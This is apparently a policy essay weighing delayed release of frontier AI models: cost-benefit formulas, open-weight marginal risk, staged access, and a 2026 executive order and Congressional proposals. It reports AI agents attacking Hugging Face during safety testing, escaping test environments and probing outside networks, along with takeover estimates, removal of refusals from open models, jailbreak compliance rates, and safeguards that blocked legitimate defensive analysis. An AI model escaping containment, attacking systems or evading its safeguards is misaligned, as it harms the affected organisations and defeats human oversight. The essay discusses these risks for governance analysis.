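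For a closed release, *H* should count only the harm done before the developer would have repaired the flaw anyway. If abuse builds up evenly over a year and the developer would fix the problem a month after launch, waiting for the fix prevents about a twelfth of the year's harm. This weakens the case for delay when a flaw helps people send spam, but much less so when it could help someone carry out one devastating attack, because the attack might come in the first month.

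Lost sales are an imperfect measure of what society loses from a delay, though the loss looks easier to measure because a company can forecast them. Some customers will use the company's older model or a rival's instead, so society loses less from those missed sales than the company does. Sales figures also omit benefits to the public, such as a medical discovery that comes a month later. Nobody knows *d* in advance, since a repair may take longer than planned.

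The developer bears much of the loss from waiting, while other people suffer most of the harm from a bad release. A company that considered only its own gains and losses would therefore tend to release too early, even if it estimated everything correctly. This is a reason to give outsiders some say in the decision. A regulator may wait too long, however, because the public will blame it for a disaster it allowed but seldom for a benefit it delayed.

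### What counts as corrected?

No frontier model is free of flaws, so requiring developers to remove them all before release would amount to a permanent ban. Anthropic made a similar point about the Fable 5 suspension.

An alternative to waiting until flaws are corrected is to accept a remaining risk below an agreed limit. Anthropic has since proposed such a limit in a draft bill, which Politico obtained in October 2026. Under the bill, the government could block a release if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people. According to Business Today, the danger would have to come from cyberattacks, biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control.

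The draft specifies how large the harm must be, but "foreseeable and imminent" leaves open how likely it must be. It is unclear whether the worked example's 10% chance of $10 billion in damage would qualify. The damage limit would also exclude some delays that are worth their cost. Suppose a flaw has an even chance of causing $0.9 billion in damage, and a month's work would remove half of that risk. The repair is worth $225 million and the delay costs $200 million, but the harm is below the limit. This may be acceptable, since the developer could still choose to wait, and it is reasonable to require a stronger case before the government stops a product by force.

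Testers would then have to turn the limit into something observable. A standard could require, for example, that experts fail to find a universal jailbreak for biology within a stated number of hours. Companies could plan for such a rule, but whoever set the number of hours would be judging how much risk to accept. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) pointed out after the Fable 5 suspension that the United States had no clear answer about who should make that judgement or on what evidence.

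### Do defenders lose time?

A delay also keeps the model from people who would use it to protect others. Mozilla used early access to Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox, roughly ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6. If Anthropic had withheld the model from everyone, those flaws would probably have gone unfixed for longer.

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, used game theory to compare three policies: releasing a model to everyone at once, withholding it from everyone, and giving it to defenders first. In their model, an attacker has to discover a software flaw and write code to exploit it. A defender has to discover the same flaw, write, test and send out a patch, and then wait up to nine weeks for users to install it. Each week, each side attempts one step, and its chance of success depends on the AI model it is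 using.

The average time for a step, in weeks, is one divided by its weekly chance of success. If both sides have Mythos Preview, the paper's estimates imply that an attacker needs about seven weeks to prepare an attack (1/0.31 + 1/0.26), while a defender needs about ten to send out a patch. If the attacker has only Opus 4.6, preparation takes nearly 12 weeks, so on average the patch comes first. Giving both sides a better model speeds up both but leaves the attacker ahead.

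With two software flaws to defend against, the best release policy for Mythos Preview was to give defenders exclusive access for 24 weeks. This reduced the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with an immediate public release. Giving defenders access first was also the best policy in 80% to 95% of simulations that varied the models' estimated abilities.

The finding about the order of access seems more robust than the 168-day figure. The best window was half as long when there was only one flaw to defend. Five simulated experts, all run on the language model GPT-5.1, estimated the weekly chances from published test results. The researchers could not observe the harm from delay either, so they chose a value from the range in which a limited window is best in their model. They also assumed that attackers stay a full generation behind until the window closes, but a leak or a rival's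 release could end the defenders' advantage on the first day.

The simple rule also omits the harm that occurs while release is delayed. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) includes this harm in its model, which is mainly about open weights. Attackers may get similar abilities elsewhere before defenders have the new model.

The need to help defenders is an argument against withholding a model from everyone, but a developer can give defenders early access and still delay the public release. The delay gives other companies time to repair their software, and the model itself may need no correction. This works for cybersecurity because a patch can reach millions of computers within weeks. Early access is likely to help less against biological weapons, since a new vaccine takes much longer to develop and distribute.

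### Does a pass give false assurance?

A model that passes an official test may seem safer than it is. Carpenter and Ezell note that the bank stress tests regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Tests of AI models can have similar gaps, and official approval might persuade customers and politicians that nobody needs to look further.

Companies could also train their models to pass the tests. A commenter on Marcus's article compared this with Volkswagen, whose diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them. Keeping the tests secret and changing them often could guard against this, but outsiders would then struggle to tell whether the regulator was being fair. Hassabis proposes updating the tests about once a quarter and eventually having the standards body write some that the companies have never seen.

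The examiner may also be too lenient. Hassabis's model for the standards body is FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American stockbrokers. Fortune (2026) reports that a former FINRA enforcement chief considers the organisation's fines too low to change the behaviour of some large firms. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted", it labelled none, although a consulting firm thought at least 13 deserved it.

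Someone can accept all of this and still want release to depend on testing, because a failed test is much more informative than a passed one. If experts extract a workable attack plan from a model, the developer learns of a definite flaw and can act on it. A sensible rule would block release after a serious failure but would not treat a pass as proof of safety, and the company would still have to monitor the model. Drug regulators already work roughly like this, since they can change a label or withdraw a product years after approving it.

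### Who gains from a gate?

Al-Qareh warns that if approval cost anything like Hinton's billion dollars, only the largest companies could afford it, and start-ups would disappear from the market. The calculation above supports part of his objection, because a billion-dollar test would cost twice the $0.5 billion of expected harm that the repair averts in the example, even before counting the delay. Amodei and Hassabis both run companies that could afford to comply.

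The usual reply is to exempt everyone below the frontier. Hassabis would exempt non-frontier models, such as those from start-ups and universities. Belfield would set the limit by the amount of computing used in training, at a level only a few companies could reach, and only once or twice a year. He expects compliance to cost them a small fraction of their spending.

An exemption protects most small developers, but not a newcomer that has just caught up with the leaders. Carpenter and Ezell point out that cheaper training methods, or improvements to an existing model, could bring smaller organisations to the frontier. A computing threshold might not cover their models, while one based on test scores would, and would hold a small firm to the same requirements as Google.

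As an alternative, al-Qareh proposes making companies buy insurance and pay for any damage they cause. Insurers would examine the models and charge careless developers more. This could work well for fraud or ordinary hacking. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, explains that insurance and compensation funds would not be enough for the worst cases, because nobody can pay for the harm after a catastrophe.

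A delay also gives power to the people who already have the model. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay that shares many of the safety movement's concerns, argues that a wide gap between companies' internal models and public ones leaves society less able to understand and respond to the technology. The public also goes without tools that could help it reason and coordinate, and outside safety researchers have a weaker model to study. The essay suggests giving selected researchers, policymakers and businesses early access, which would recover some of these benefits.

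But then somebody has to select who gets early access, a role that Altman didn't want the government to have with GPT-5.6 Sol. The length of the delay also matters. A 30-day review gives those selected only a small advantage. Landolt and colleagues recommend giving defenders 168 days, which is almost as long as the six months al-Qareh says it takes for a model to become obsolete. With a delay that long, the public would always be nearly a generation behind the selected group, which may be good for software security but bad for almost everyone else who could use the model.

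### Can developers learn more from real use?

A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that pre-release testing focuses on the wrong thing, because a system's behaviour in the world matters more than its test scores. It favours a safety management system that continues after release.

A developer can delay public release and still learn from use by releasing the model in stages. Staged release is less useful for detecting abuse than for finding ordinary faults, though, because the early users are usually people the developer trusts. A criminal is unlikely to be among them, and if one is, the developer may not find out until an attack has succeeded.

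Promises to study a product after its release also have a poor record. Carpenter and Ezell cite a review of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, the drugs' makers had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to carry out further studies. Once a product is on sale, its maker has less reason to look for problems. A regulator that wants to learn from a model's use after release would therefore need the power to demand the data and to restrict the model if the results were bad.

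Public use is a good way to discover a model's flaws when the mistakes are small and reversible. A developer can reasonably learn after launch that its model writes convincing spam, but it should not plan to wait until then to find out whether the model helps people make a biological weapon.

### Is release the right point to test?

Delaying public release until flaws are corrected does not prevent harm that happens before release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) points out that crash tests and clinical trials suit products that mainly endanger their users. A powerful AI model can endanger the public before its developer releases it. Thieves might steal its weights, an employee might use it to cause harm, or the model might pursue goals that nobody intended. The first two are forms of abuse, and testing shortly before release comes too late to prevent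 them.

Events in 2026 strengthened this argument. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during safety testing, and Business Today also reported that models escaped their test environments and probed outside networks that year. Delaying public release could not have prevented these incidents, because the models had not been released. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, concluded after the Hugging Face attack that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". He expects a capable model with bad goals to cause damage during training or internal tests.

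Hobbhahn's conclusion is more convincing for models that act on their own than for abuse. Most would-be abusers are outside the company, so they still get access at public release. METR itself thinks pre-release testing can prevent many harms, such as cybercrime by customers and the spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction. It calls such testing probably necessary but insufficient.

METR wants companies to begin earlier and, at a minimum, test for dangerous capabilities before their staff use a model widely. It also wants them to predict what a model will be able to do before they train it, secure the weights, monitor internal use and tell the public how they manage these risks. Securing the weights is especially urgent because they remain worth stealing for as long as a company keeps them, even if it stops using the model.

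A test before internal use need not take long. Anthropic's review of Mythos Preview lasted 24 hours. At the $0.2 billion a month assumed in the example, a day's delay would cost about $7 million, so even a small reduction in a serious risk could justify the delay. A day is enough for a first check but too short for the slower tests that involve outside experts.

Earlier tests are also risky, as the Hugging Face attack showed. Testers need to isolate a model before they know how dangerous it is, and finding out may require giving it realistic tools and targets. Chan supports earlier testing and stronger isolation but doubts they solve the underlying problem, because it is hard to build a secure container for something much smarter than its builders.

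If the law required testing only before public release, companies would have another reason not to release their best models. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect the most advanced systems to be used first inside the companies that build them. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* adds that some might never be used outside those companies. A company can use such a model to speed up its own research, out of sight of regulators and competitors. Strict requirements for public release, with none for earlier internal use, could therefore increase the concentration of power that worries opponents of delay.

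Belfield would eventually extend the approval requirement to training the largest models, and compares this with the permission that companies need for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments. But no model exists to test before training, so the regulator would have to rely on forecasts of the model's abilities. Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is sceptical of new regulation but considers it more practical, at least in principle, to make companies evaluate internal models before using them to develop new ones. He still asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model was safe enough.

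Another proposal, which Axios reported in June, is to assess each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter, whether or not the company plans to release them. By December, according to AP, continuous independent evaluation was among the leading ideas in Congress. Regular assessments would reduce the incentive to hide a model and would give testers more time with it. But a company can finish and launch a model between assessments, and may add tools or weaken a filter just before the launch, so someone would still have to check the version about to be released.

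## Should open-weight release face a stricter test?

Many people want a stricter test for open-weight release because a developer can fix a closed model after launch but can't fix or recall weights that people have already downloaded. They also believe that the safeguards that make a capable model tolerable don't survive publication, that the weights would help abusers more than existing models and tools do, and that abusers couldn't get this help elsewhere if the developer withheld the weights. If all of this is true of a model, it should have to pass a harder test for open-weight release than for use as a closed service.

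It makes sense to apply the same limit on risk to open and closed models, because a given harm is equally bad for victims whichever kind the attacker used. The same limit still means a stricter test for open models, which will reach it at a lower level of capability because their developers can't filter requests or ban users. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, recommend lower capability thresholds for open models for this reason. Some of them work for Z.AI, the Chinese company behind the open-weight GLM models, so the lower thresholds would apply to their own employer's products.

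### Can anyone take the weights back?

Once a developer releases a model's weights, it can't take back the copies people have downloaded, even if it stops offering the download. It can still release a closed model's weights later, so it has a reason to wait if it expects to learn something soon that could change its decision, such as the result of a test already under way.

Irreversibility also affects whether a delay is justified. If a developer would repair a closed model one month after launch, releasing it with the flaw exposes the public to one month of harm. With open weights, the added harm continues until somebody else publishes equally capable weights. If that takes four months and the monthly harm is the same, the flaw does four times as much harm.

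MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that governments can still restrict a model after its weights are published. People usually download weights from a platform such as Hugging Face or run them on servers rented from companies such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and a government can order those companies to stop hosting or running the model. He expects a ban to drive a dangerous model onto the dark web, where it would be much less attractive to ordinary users. His expectation is plausible for the largest models because running and fine-tuning them takes substantial computing power and expertise, as Tse and colleagues note. A ban would be least effective against a well-funded group that had already copied the weights and had its own servers.

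### Do the safeguards survive?

Refusal training usually doesn't last once a model's weights are released. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported in October 2026 that Hugging Face listed more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliterated", which describes a model whose refusals someone has removed. A user with no technical skill can download one.

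Some developers also build in little protection. British and American government testers jointly examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The Decoder reports that the model's safeguards didn't block exploit development or other offensive hacking. In a 2025 test by CAISI, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used common jailbreaks, compared with 8% for American reference models, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. Better refusals would stop some casual abuse, but not anyone willing to look for a copy modified to remove them.

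Publishing a model's weights also ends the developer's ability to watch for abuse. In September 2026, Anthropic revealed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. CBS News points out that Anthropic could detect this and ban the accounts partly because it oversees the system Claude runs on. A developer whose users run the model on their own computers would probably not have known about the misuse.

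MacCarthy replies that people can strip the safeguards from closed models too, either by fine-tuning them or by distillation, training another model on their answers. He concludes that safeguards are worth requiring in both cases. That seems right, but the developer of a closed model can withdraw access to fine-tuning or close the user's account when it discovers the problem. A developer that has released the weights can do neither, so testers have to assume before release that the refusals are gone, as OpenAI did for gpt-oss.

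### What does the release add?

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, define marginal risk as how much open models increase the risk to society from deliberate misuse, beyond closed models or existing technologies such as web search. Measuring it means subtracting the risk without the release from the risk with it, so the result depends on which technologies are included in the baseline. Suppose, with invented figures, that the yearly chance of a successful attack is 1.0% if attackers have only search engines, 1.5% if they also have today's open models, and 1.6% if they have a new one as well. The new model adds 0.1 percentage points to today's risk, but comparing it with search engines alone would give an increase of 0.6 points.

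Analysts can also compare an open release with a closed release of the same model. Kapoor and colleagues value this comparison because people making it have to ask how well the closed model's safeguards work, instead of assuming that a closed release is safe.

Their method has six steps. The analyst describes the threat and who would carry it out, estimates the risk without open models, lists the existing defences, looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily society could defend against it, and states the remaining uncertainties. When they checked seven published studies of misuse, six left some of this out. Those six couldn't show on their own that open models had increased the risk, though they weren't necessarily wrong.

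Kapoor and colleagues then applied the method to two kinds of abuse. They judged the marginal risk low, as of early 2024, for automated searches for software flaws. Attackers already had tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and even a closed developer would struggle to tell a criminal's request from a security researcher's. They judged the risk considerable for sexual images of people made without their consent, because users could fine-tune open image models to depict a particular person, and many of these models ran on an ordinary phone or laptop.

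The judgement about software flaws needs reconsidering. It was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that improved models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. By 2026, closed models could find and exploit unknown flaws without human guidance, and open models were some months behind.

Even an accurate estimate of marginal risk isn't enough to decide whether to release a model's weights. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't include a comparison of the risk with the benefits of openness and can't cover dangers nobody has thought of.

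### When small additions add up

If ten releases each add 0.1 percentage points, the yearly chance of an attack in the example rises from 1.5% to 2.5%. Yet each developer could truthfully say that its model added very little risk. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this a "boiling frog" scenario and warns that it could end with the release of an unacceptably dangerous model.

The obvious remedy is to measure every release against a fixed limit, or against the level of risk in a fixed year, but this can require a developer to withhold a model even when doing so would not lower the risk. If nine developers have already published their models, for example, the risk will still be 2.4% even if the tenth withholds its own. A developer that wants to know whether its own restraint would help should therefore compare its model with today's models, while a government that could restrain all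 ten developers should look at the total risk.

Tse and colleagues combine a relative standard with an absolute one. They would match the amount of testing to how a model compares with the best closed models, with outside audits for a model that exceeds them and simplified checks for one far behind. They would also set "red lines", outcomes they consider unacceptable whatever other models can do, and have developers periodically review whether accumulated risk calls for a different threshold. The red lines matter most because, as the frontier advances, a model far behind it may still be more dangerous than last year's best, and simplified checks might miss this.

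### How much harm can withholding prevent?

If a developer withholds its weights and somebody else publishes equally capable ones *L* months later, abusers can then use those instead. Withholding therefore averts at most *h* × *L* of harm, where *h* is the dollar value of the extra harm the withheld weights would have caused each month. For example, if *h* is $0.3 billion and equally capable weights will appear in four months, withholding averts at most $1.2 billion. That is a ninth of the $10.8 billion estimated by counting all three years that people would use the weights.

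Opponents of restrictions can fairly use this substitution argument to show that withholding achieves less than it seems to. It doesn't show that withholding is a mistake. Honest users get the substitute after *L* months too, so they also stop losing out at that point. If openness would have brought them benefits worth *c* a month, the net gain from withholding is (*h* − *c*) × *L*. A shorter wait shrinks the gain but can't turn it into a loss. A one-off cost *F* can, for example if customers switch to a rival during the wait and never return. Withholding then pays if

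(*h* − *c*) × *L* > *F*

With release causing $0.3 billion of harm and $0.2 billion of benefits a month, and withholding carrying a one-off cost of $0.2 billion, withholding is worthwhile only if the substitute is more than two months away.

### How far behind are open models?

Several groups have measured how far open models trail closed ones. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, put the average lag since January at four months on its general capability index, compared with its earlier estimate of three. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months before them. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

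It is tempting to use these figures as *L*, but they measure something else. They show how long after a closed model an open one caught up. *L* is the time until somebody replaces the particular weights that a developer withholds, so it depends on who is withholding them. The table uses the $0.3 billion of monthly harm from the example, and the waits are illustrations:

| Who withholds the weights | When could abusers get equally capable ones? | Most harm averted |
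|---|---|---|
| A developer whose model is no better than the best open one | Immediately | None |
| The leading open-weight developer, with a rival one month behind | After 1 month | $0.3 billion |
| A leading closed developer that had considered publishing its best model | After 4 to 7 months, if the measured lags persist | $1.2–2.1 billion |
| Every capable developer, under a rule that holds for two years | After 24 months | $7.2 billion |

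A single open-weight developer may therefore have much less than four months. Petropoulos and colleagues note that rivals matched OpenAI's gpt-oss within weeks. A rule that covered everyone could make the wait much longer than any measured lag, because those lags were measured when open-weight developers could publish whenever they liked.

The way researchers calculate a lag can also make the wait for an open model look too short. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) measures an open model's lag from the first closed model that scored at least as well. Suppose one closed model scores 50 in January, another scores 55 in March, and an open model scores 55 in July. The measured lag is four months, from March to July. But if no other open model reached 50 before July, people waited six months for one that could match the January model.

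General scores can also be a poor guide to a particular danger. Moonshot says that Kimi K3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at rebuilding software projects from scratch, but The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 trailed the leading American models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. For a release decision, the relevant *L* is the time until another open model offers the same dangerous ability. AISI has measured the lag for hacking, but nobody appears to have done so for biology.

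Finally, publishing the weights may shorten later waits, because competitors can study and build on the weights. Withholding a model may therefore delay the next one as well. None of the measured lags includes this effect.

### What could a few months buy?

A delay does more good if people use it to prepare. In cybersecurity, the worst months are probably those just after a new ability appears, when few people have repaired the flaws that models can now find. Avoiding those months could prevent far more harm than avoiding the same number of average months.

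Landolt and colleagues estimate that one round of repairs with Mythos Preview takes about 19 weeks (just over four months) if users are slow to install the patch. A four-month delay would therefore be almost long enough, and a seven-month delay more than long enough, provided that the developer lets defenders use the model in the meantime.

Defenders already get some time to prepare because they can use closed models before open ones catch up. The Decoder reports that AISI warned this time is shrinking as the gap narrows.

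A few months would help much less against biological weapons. In July 2026, Anthropic published Amodei's reply to the technology industry's defence of open weights. He worries that a capable model could quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while defending against it would take years even in the best case. Four months might still be enough for some suppliers of synthetic DNA to improve their checks on orders.

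Tse and colleagues' thresholds depend partly on society's ability to withstand an attack. The same weights could therefore be too dangerous to publish this year but acceptable later, once defences have improved. This is a good reason to postpone some releases rather than rule them out permanently, as long as someone is building the defences.

### What do people gain from open weights?

Hospitals and banks can run an open-weight model on their own computers, without sending confidential records to its developer. Companies can adapt it to a specialised job or a language that large developers neglect. Researchers can study its internal workings. They can also repeat old experiments, which is difficult with closed models because developers regularly retire them. Kapoor and colleagues add that openness lets more people decide what a model should and shouldn't say.

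They also mention some limits. Weights don't reveal what data the developer used, so outsiders can't fully trace the source of a bias. Competition among open models is unlikely to reduce the power of the few companies that supply the chips.

Open weights can also help defenders directly. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents, running on closed models, attacked Hugging Face. When the company's staff asked leading closed models to help analyse the intrusion, the models' safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it. The staff finished the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model they could run on their own servers, according to the Manhattan Institute.

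This is good evidence that defenders need a capable model that no other company can switch off or restrict in an emergency. It is weaker evidence for publishing the weights of the most powerful models immediately, because GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models on cyber tasks and was still good enough. Closed developers could have solved the problem by approving Hugging Face's security team in advance, although a smaller company without advance approval might have had to wait for it during an attack.

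### The July 2026 letter and its critics

Kimi K3 approached the performance of leading American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers accused of stealing American research through distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 24 July, technology companies responded with an open letter, which Microsoft published as *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Writing in Fortune that day, Lichtenberg (2026) reported 25 signatories. By 3 August, Microsoft counted more than 270, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI.

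The letter concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because developers lose control of them and modified versions are hard to trace. It argues that prohibition is the wrong response because defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and outsiders can find and fix weaknesses in a model they can examine. It adds that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that if everyone depends on a few of them, each becomes a single point of failure. Many signatories sell chips, cloud services or software, and would profit from cheap models. Google and OpenAI also signed, although open models compete with their closed ones.

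Anthropic did not sign. In his reply, Amodei said the company had never advocated a ban, and he called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He thinks barring American businesses from using Chinese open models would protect companies like his from competition but would not stop criminals, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and would use the results to judge whether openness makes a particular model more dangerous.

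The letter also supports rigorous evaluation and red-teaming, so the two positions are closer than the publicity suggested. They differ on whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more, and biology is his main example. Hugging Face's experience supports the letter's position on cybersecurity, where defenders can put a model to work immediately. Amodei has the stronger case on biology, where defences take years. The letter also doesn't specify what should happen to a model that fails its tests, and a release gate would need a rule for that.

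The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees government restrictions as the greater danger at present because they could hold back innovation, limit people's choices and weaken American competitors. It notes that open models now reach more than 90% of the capability of closed ones. This makes them more useful to honest customers, but also means an ability that worries testers in a closed model will probably soon appear in an open one.

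AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) would permit powerful open models by default and restrict one only if it posed an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures couldn't reduce. It argues that applying the same rule to open and closed models burdens open developers more, since they can't control what users do after release. It also argues that keeping open models behind the frontier would leave people renting essential technology from a handful of companies. Still, if necessary, it would accept a requirement for outside evaluation before release and a written explanation of the decision.

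Requiring confident evidence of harm before withholding a model is reasonable when a mistake is easy to correct. With open weights, though, the most convincing evidence would be a serious attack after publication, when it is too late to withdraw the model. Waiting for that evidence means accepting the risk of the first attack, but requiring proof of safety would block almost every release, because testing can't provide such proof. A workable rule has to base release decisions on test results, before anyone knows how much harm would follow.

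### Could a very dangerous release still be worth it?

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a forum post written soon after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, estimates that open models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average. Most years might have no such deaths, but the average is high because the models would slightly raise the chance of a pandemic. The post puts Covid-19's toll at around 30 million, so an extra 0.1% yearly chance of a similar pandemic would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year. The author thinks the added chance would be somewhat larger. An average of 100,000 would require an added chance of about 0.33%, or deadlier pandemics.

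The estimate compares a world that has such open models with one that has none and protects its closed models well, so it doesn't measure the effect of one release among many. But if a developer were about to publish the first such model, and the next were four months away, withholding it would avert up to 33,000 expected deaths. If the estimate is even roughly right, a short delay could be very valuable.

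The author still thinks the benefits of publishing the weights probably outweigh the deaths, but doesn't endorse publishing them. Open weights would help outside researchers work on keeping AI systems under human control, and would make the public more aware of what AI can do. The conclusion depends on the author's belief that AI has roughly a 30% chance of taking over. The author acknowledges that release would do more harm than good without these benefits, and says the case for openness would be much weaker if companies gave outside safety researchers better access to closed models. Someone who accepts this reasoning could therefore try to secure that access first, which would bring much of the benefit without publishing the weights.

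The author's view changes for more capable models, because publication would probably be harmful once a model could speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half, or copy itself and survive without human help. The author also expects the biological danger to rise sharply once models can accelerate research into new weapons. For less capable models, the post recommends screening DNA orders much more strictly and removing virology material from the training data, which the author guesses might cut the risk to a half or a third.

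### Tiers, delays and schedules

Many proposals lie between immediate publication and permanent secrecy. Özcan and colleagues, at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, want developers to open a model only as far as they can show it is safe. Most models could stay open. For a risky model with clear scientific value, they suggest letting only approved researchers download it, as some medical databases do, or letting people use it in a sandbox without receiving the weights. They accept that some future models might never be safe to open.

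The sandbox gives researchers less freedom, but it is the safer of these options because the developer can still close it. A single leaked copy can make a restricted download public, as happened with Meta's LLaMA.

Tse and colleagues propose three zones. In the green zone, a developer can publish the weights because the risk would be acceptable even if someone removed the safeguards or fine-tuned the model for harm. In the yellow zone, it should limit or stage access, and in the red zone it should suspend the release. They cite Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example of staging. Z.AI first let selected security partners test the model, then gave more people access through an API, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. DeepSeek's December 2026 policy also allows staged release, but neither company has to let an outsider decide when a stage is complete.

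American AI developers want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats and the copying of their models. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank, proposes granting it to companies that promise to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once those models have passed independent risk evaluations. The institute is mainly concerned about China's lead in open models. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones.

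The plan's aims conflict. A model that only matches the best Chinese open model adds little risk, but gives customers little reason to switch. A better one could win them over, but might also give abusers new capabilities. The institute believes there is a range of models strong enough to compete and safe enough to publish, though it admits the range may be narrow. Developers might widen it by removing dangerous knowledge while improving ordinary skills, which seems more feasible for biology than for hacking. The schedule would also put pressure on evaluators, so the promise to publish would have to exclude any model that failed testing.

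All of these plans work better if they cover more developers. If only American companies had to pass a test, it would delay the release of equally capable weights only until a Chinese company published some. Amodei says that testing would have to be global to be effective, and thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons because it has an interest in preventing them. MacCarthy would make safety tests a condition of selling any model in the United States, open or closed. He thinks this would give the American government bargaining power.

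## Who can block a release under current and proposed law?

No law in force in the United States requires a developer to get permission before releasing an AI model, but the federal government has used export controls to take one model away from the public. Several proposals in Congress would create such a requirement, but none had become law by early December 2026. In the EU, the European Commission can demand that a developer restrict or withdraw a model.

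### Executive Order 14409

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave three departments 60 days to create classified tests of models' hacking abilities and design a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is capable enough to count as a "covered frontier model". The developer can then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together.

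The 30 days therefore end when partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. The order sets no minimum length for the partner stage. An earlier draft allowed the government up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Thirty days is still longer than any of the outside testing periods that miclchen collected. The classified tests cover only cyber abilities. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would not qualify, although CAISI can test for that ability under its own voluntary agreements.

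Section 3 of the order states that it doesn't authorise any mandatory licence or permit for developing, publishing or releasing a model. This limits only what officials can do under that section, and another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws. The government used one of those powers against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer couldn't sue under it if a review ran past 30 days.

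CBS News (2026) reported that the White House finalised the framework in August but had not published it as of 10 September. The framework reportedly exempts open-weight models, an approach that MacCarthy opposes. The order doesn't distinguish between open-weight and other models, and outsiders can't judge how far the exemption goes without seeing the framework. The exemption would be hard to justify on the risks alone, because nobody can recall published weights.

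The Federation of American Scientists also criticises the secrecy. In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), it objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It suggests that research centres that already do classified work for the government, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, should assess the tests, and that a civilian agency should publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. Assessing the tests would take time. Keeping test questions secret makes them harder to train for, but that doesn't justify keeping the partner criteria secret.

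### Does the government already approve releases in practice?

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a briefing from the AI news site Transformer, describes a proposed licensing law as "in effect formalizing the Trump administration's current approach". The briefing doesn't list the evidence for this claim, but two cases from June support it.

In the first case, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter (Mills, 2026, *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*). Such a letter tells a company it needs a licence for a particular export, even if the general rules don't require one. Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in response. In the second case, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request. If the Commerce Secretary had warned against a public release without approval, as Techopedia reported, that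 request was close to an order.

Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration in August to complain about its handling of both companies' models. *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026) called the oversight unpredictable and the standards for judging a model's risk opaque. The senators belong to the opposition, but their description fits the known facts. The government tested Fable 5 before its launch, let the launch go ahead and intervened three days later.

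An approval system would normally have an application, published criteria, a deadline and a decision that the company could challenge. None of these is visible here. The two cases show that the government can stop or slow a release by a large American developer when it wants to, but not that developers routinely need its consent. An occasional, unpredictable veto may be harder for companies to plan for than a licence. It also protects the public less, because nobody outside the government knows which models it examined or why it let them through.

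### The proposals before Congress

Five proposals would give the government a clearer power to block a model:

| Proposal | Who tests | What can block a model | Who decides | Time limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American AI Security Act | The NSA | Failure to carry out the NSA's recommendations | Commerce Department, under rules it writes with the NSA and others | 30 days, plus one extension of 30; the developer may release the model if the review runs over |
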